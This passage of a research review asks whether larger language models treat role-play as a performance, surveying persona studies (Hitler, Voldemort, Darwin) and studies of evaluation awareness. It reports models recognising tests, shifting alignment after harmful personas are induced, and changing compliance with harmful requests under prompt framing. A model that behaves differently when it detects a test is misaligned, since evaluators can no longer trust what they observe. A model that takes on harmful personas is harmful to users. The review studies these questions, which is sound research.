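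Size alone doesn't explain the results, because models of the same size differ so much. It could still matter, because a larger model knows more about the people it plays and may learn more from the same post-training. The SimBench results fit both explanations. On this evidence, post-training better explains large differences between models of similar size, while differences within a model family probably reflect both size and post-training.

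A better test would give several sizes of one model the same post-training and examine each size after every stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that a shortage of openly released models from each stage has held back this kind of research. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often alternate between training methods, which leaves no clear stages to compare.

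Suitable models exist for testing this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, each available before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Tülu 3 is also available at every size after each of three post-training stages, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used these versions to track unintended habits that models picked up in fine-tuning. Later stages sometimes strengthened the habits and sometimes weakened them, with no clear pattern, so researchers would need to test every stage rather than infer the earlier ones from the final model.

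Researchers could run the historical personas, truth probe and challenge test of Sturgeon and colleagues on all four sizes of OLMo 2. This would show whether depth of role-play changes with size, with training, or only when both increase. The comparison would be imperfect because the four sizes came out at different times between November 2024 and April 2025, and the published list includes an extra intermediate stage of reinforcement learning for the smallest. Researchers could avoid this by applying one post-training recipe to all four base models.

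## Do larger models treat a role as a performance for an audience?

The claim that larger models perform a role means that they play the character for someone, as well as keeping their facts straight while in character. The best support comes from research on whether models can recognise a test. In two model families, larger models were more likely to explain their verdict by referring to what the tester wanted. Other families showed no such increase with size, and none of this research examined how models play assigned characters, so it doesn't show that a model of any size adjusts a role to suit its audience.

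### Who could the audience be?

Suppose a user asks a model to play Darwin and explain how light crosses empty space. The audience might be the user, an evaluator who scores how well the reply fits Darwin, or the readers of a novel in which the user will print the reply as dialogue. These audiences want different things. A novel's readers might enjoy a confident speech about the aether, but a user revising for a physics exam needs to know that it doesn't exist.

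To show that a model performs for one of these audiences, researchers would first have to find activations that represent who is listening or what that person wants. Changing those activations while keeping the role and the request fixed should change the performance. The model's representation of the facts should stay the same, because otherwise the model has taken on the character's beliefs as well.

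It also matters who is performing. The default assistant might be playing Darwin at the user's request, which is performance in a fairly ordinary sense. Qwen 3 32B, for example, could play a broker of insider information while researchers held its activations close to its default. The main accounts of role-play disagree about whether the model is also playing the assistant.

### What the accounts of role-play imply about size

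Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), as Sturgeon and colleagues summarise it, that we understand chatbots better as role-players than as beings with humanlike mental states. This applies to the default assistant as well as to assigned characters such as Darwin or Voldemort. The account includes no minimum size for role-play, so it gives no reason to think that small models believe they are their characters while large ones only act. If anything, it counts against that division, because it also treats a small chatbot playing Darwin as a role-player.

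*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's account, in which post-training brings out one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned in pretraining. In this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model writes. The model chooses a persona that fits the context, so it has to infer who is probably speaking. A larger model might do this better, but the inference doesn't require any idea of who is listening. The version on the forum LessWrong lists the effect of scale as an open question, but that question is about scaling up reinforcement learning, which a developer can do without adding parameters.

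Chalmers disagrees that the assistant is just another role. "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant," he wrote in a Twitter debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*. Roughly, an actor who plays a generous man may be mean offstage, but a person must actually be generous to realise the character. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the Anthropic account, raised the case of a transcript in which the next speaker is John F. Kennedy and the model supplies the line "I was born in 1917." It would be odd to say the model has realised Kennedy. Lindsey allowed that post-training might set the Assistant apart from other characters, but thought a lot of evidence pointed the other way.

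Chalmers's distinction between realising a character and merely playing it does not directly imply anything about size either. A small model might, after long training, realise a character that a large model merely plays after a one-line prompt.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* comes closest to a prediction about size. It argues that the Assistant is a better description than Kennedy of the thing producing the text. The real Kennedy could phone his wife or sign a cheque, but a model playing him would fail if it tried. Its output is also evidence that it isn't Kennedy, who didn't know every common programming language. A model that takes itself to be the Assistant doesn't meet these contradictions, because it really does deal with users, files and Python interpreters.

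The essay concludes that a "sufficiently powerful inference process" will push a model towards an accurate account of itself. If larger models draw better inferences, they should be harder to convince that they are Kennedy. But an accurate account also depends on evidence, some of which comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives the results. A small model with a lot of this training might therefore describe itself more accurately than a large base model. The essay also notes that large base models contain a lot of information about language models but often fail to draw the implications. Even a model with a perfectly accurate account of itself might represent nothing about its audience.

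A reader replied that a model's representation of itself can differ from its character's beliefs. For example, a model could write Kennedy as baffled by a Python interpreter while itself representing exactly what was going on. On this view, a model can play Kennedy and still have an accurate self-model, and we would expect it to have one if it was only playing him.

### Inferring a part from examples

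Personas built from examples in context provide some evidence that a model works out what its user wants. Berczi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 varying numbers of questions and answers about Hitler's life, each harmless in itself, such as his favourite music. They then asked five questions about the model's identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 times each. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. As Llama took on the identity, its average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The facts included none of Hitler's political views, so the model must have supplied those from what it already knew.

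A reader who tried something similar with 15 facts found that Llama often commented on the exercise instead of joining in. One reply said the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. Berczi answered that his team had seen the same thing, which is why he describes these personas as largely role-play. The reader had put all the facts in one message, which reads more like a profile than a conversation and may have encouraged such comments. Still, this is some evidence that a large model can represent the user's purpose when it takes on a role.

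A larger model doesn't always seem to treat a role as a performance for an audience. In early findings, some replies showed that the model was imitating someone, whether it wrote in the first or the third person, while others showed no awareness of this. The findings don't include rates for these kinds of reply. Comparing those rates across several sizes of one model would test the performance claim much more directly than counting the facts needed to induce the persona.

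Of the three models in the main comparison, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler almost every time by 15 facts, Qwen3-Next 80B took longer, and GPT-OSS 120B resisted most. Resistance rose with total size, but three different developers made these models, so size may not be the cause. Llama also uses far more parameters for each token than GPT-OSS 120B does, so by that count the larger model identified as Hitler first. The ranking also depends on the character. GPT-4.1 resisted Hitler more than Llama did, but after a single fact it answered as the murderous version of the Terminator about 44% of the time, compared with about 30% for Llama after 32 facts.

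In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary AI answers and put tags around the Hitler facts. Llama then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the AI answers reversed the effect. The tags were only formatting and carried no information about who was reading. Switching a role on and off is therefore poor evidence that a model represents an audience, even though an actor performing for one would switch in much the same way.

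### Are fine-tuned personas less of an act?

Berczi's suggestion that fine-tuned personas are more fully realised has some support. His team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then tried to restore the assistant persona by filling the context with ordinary AI answers. More training made the Hitler persona harder to dislodge. The ordinary answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

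In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues scored how firmly GPT-4.1 spoke as Voldemort on a scale from 0 to 1, partly by asking it to step out of character. The score was 0.48 with examples in context and 0.72 after fine-tuning, as Berczi's suggestion would predict. But it was 0.99 with a system prompt, even though a prompt is the most explicit request for an act. The prompt told the model to answer all later questions in character, so a refusal to step out may only show that it was following the prompt.

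A test with a shorter prompt supports this explanation. When the researchers cut the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort", the score for speaking as Voldemort fell only to 0.85, but the score for how far the model's values had shifted towards harm fell much further, from 0.64 to 0.18. Most of Voldemort's effect on the model's values therefore depended on the instruction to answer as he would.

A reader of *Personascope* asked whether prompts had such a strong effect only because of model size, since a 70-billion-parameter model follows system prompts much better than an 8-billion-parameter one. If so, large models would look more deeply absorbed in a role when they were only better at following instructions. The study can't test this because it includes only one model from each of three developers. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smaller line, scored only 0.35 with a system prompt, compared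 with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers think the likely reason is Anthropic's character and safety training.

The truth probe gives less support for a difference between the two methods, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that neither examples in context nor light fine-tuning moved the character's false beliefs far towards the true region. But *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* explains why this kind of test could miss a real change. A man who comes to believe he is Jesus would probably change only his idea of who he is, and still represent tables and weather as before. Similarly, a fine-tuned model might represent itself as Darwin without changing how it represents the aether.

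### Do larger models recognise tests more often?

Evaluators are the only kind of audience for which there are many comparisons by size. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen everyday one:

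$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{everyday}})$$

If two test prompts score 3 and 1 and two everyday prompts score 2 and 0, the test prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that models' awareness of being evaluated grows with size according to a power law. They applied linear probes to the activations of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to score high by luck. The researchers also left out of the main analysis the Qwen models, in which awareness didn't rise with size, because of unusual results and possible contamination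 from benchmark data.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* used the same kind of probe and the same test questions on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, which the earlier study had left out, and three sizes of Gemma 2. The signal did not follow a power law in either family. It rose and fell irregularly with size in Qwen 2.5 and declined as models grew in Gemma 2. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions, so contamination is a weak reason for leaving Qwen out.

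The kind of clue that models mention does seem to change with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models whether a text came from a test and had them explain their answers. Another model then sorted the explanations. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters almost always cited surface features, such as multiple-choice options or an invented place called "Exampleville". Larger models referred more often to the purpose behind the text, though surface features still accounted for at least 60% of the explanations from every model.

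*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured how often models mention or hint, unprompted, that they are being tested. The table shows its results for two model families alongside those of the other studies.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Measure | Results, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32) | Best probe AUROC | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
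| Qwen 2.5 (same sizes) | Right answers when asked | 56.0%, 49.2%, 47.5%, 59.0%, 61.5%, 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9, 27) | Best probe AUROC | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 (same sizes) | Right answers when asked | 77.0%, 61.0%, 50.7% |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | Explanations that cite the tester's intent | 0.5%, 2.0%, 17.5% |
| Phi-3 (Mini, Medium) | Explanations that cite the tester's intent | 2.0%, 19.5% |
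| Qwen3 (8, 32) | Replies that at least hint at a test | 5.4%, 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 (7, 32) | Replies that at least hint at a test | 3.2%, 6.1% |

In the broadest study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters classify conversations as tests or real use. Performance improved only weakly with size. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to the AUROC, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for humans, and models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance.

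Much of this ability was sensitivity to the format of benchmark questions. When some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.64 to 0.49.

Commercial models do better, and the newest do best. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.89 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus is also newer. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, about as much as a tenfold increase in model size raised it in Nayan and colleagues' study.

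### From noticing a test to performing for the tester

In most of these studies, the model judges a text that somebody else might have written. Singh and Chaudhary told the model in their prompt that it was an AI researcher analysing other models' interactions. A model could do this well without ever considering whether its own conversation is a test. Li and colleagues distinguish the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to consider the possibility and act on it, but they measured only the ability.

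Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, which further weakens the evidence from explanations that mention a tester's intent. Larger models may simply be better at writing the kind of explanation an AI researcher would give.

Heidari and colleagues found hardly any link between the internal signal and what models said about being tested. Across six models, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. But steering activations towards the test side made some models talk about tests more, so the signal can affect what a model says. In the Olmo 3 family, the effect was greater in the smaller model. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest average increase in talk about tests was about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version and 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

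The distinction between tests and ordinary use was already present in the Olmo base models, before any training as an assistant, so we can't treat it as a sign that the model has learned to please an evaluator. It may only reflect that maths problems and chat messages are different kinds of writing.

Nayan and colleagues came closer to testing whether models perform for an evaluator. They gave 35 models harmful requests, and the average compliance rate was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when they added a sentence saying a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they instead added one saying the situation was real. If the models had been performing for a grader, the two sentences should have had different effects. The effects were nearly the same, which suggests that the models became more cautious whenever the prompt stressed that the request was serious.

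A similar experiment could test role-play by keeping the Darwin prompt fixed and changing only a sentence about who will read the reply, such as a novelist, a physics student or an examiner marking historical accuracy. *Personascope* already includes suitable follow-up questions, which the model answers in character, about whether the conversation is a test and whether the user means well. The team treats them as exploratory and leaves them out of its main scores.

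### A small model need not believe its role

Even if large models play their roles for an audience and small ones don't, the original claim would still need separate evidence that small models believe what their characters say. A small model playing Darwin might write that the aether fills all of space because those words are likely to follow in a text by Darwin, without representing a listener or representing itself as a Victorian naturalist.

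The evidence on depth fits this possibility better than it fits belief. After light fine-tuning on a historical figure's answers, Qwen 3 8B represented the figure's false beliefs almost as it had before. Small models also respond to prompt wording about their situation. Mistral 7B began to disclose that it was an AI once its prompt invited honesty, and Qwen2 7B complied with harmful requests 30 percentage points more often when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical. There is no more reason to call such responses a performance in a large model than in a small one.

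A small model that doesn't mention a test may also still have information about one in its activations. The strongest internal signal in *Representational Depth*, with an AUROC of 0.87, came from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama. When asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, the model gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, and about half of those answers were right.

Performance and belief can also occur together. An actor can know that an audience is watching and still share the character's politics. So we can't tell from the depth that Llama 3.3 70B showed after Open Character Training whether it also represented the user as an audience.

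To find out whether a small model believes its role, researchers would have to examine how it represents itself. They could adapt the truth probe to statements about the speaker, such as "I was born in Shrewsbury", which is true of Darwin, and "I am a language model". If the probe classified the first as true and the second as false when small models played Darwin, but not when larger models from the same family did, the result would directly support the contrast between them.
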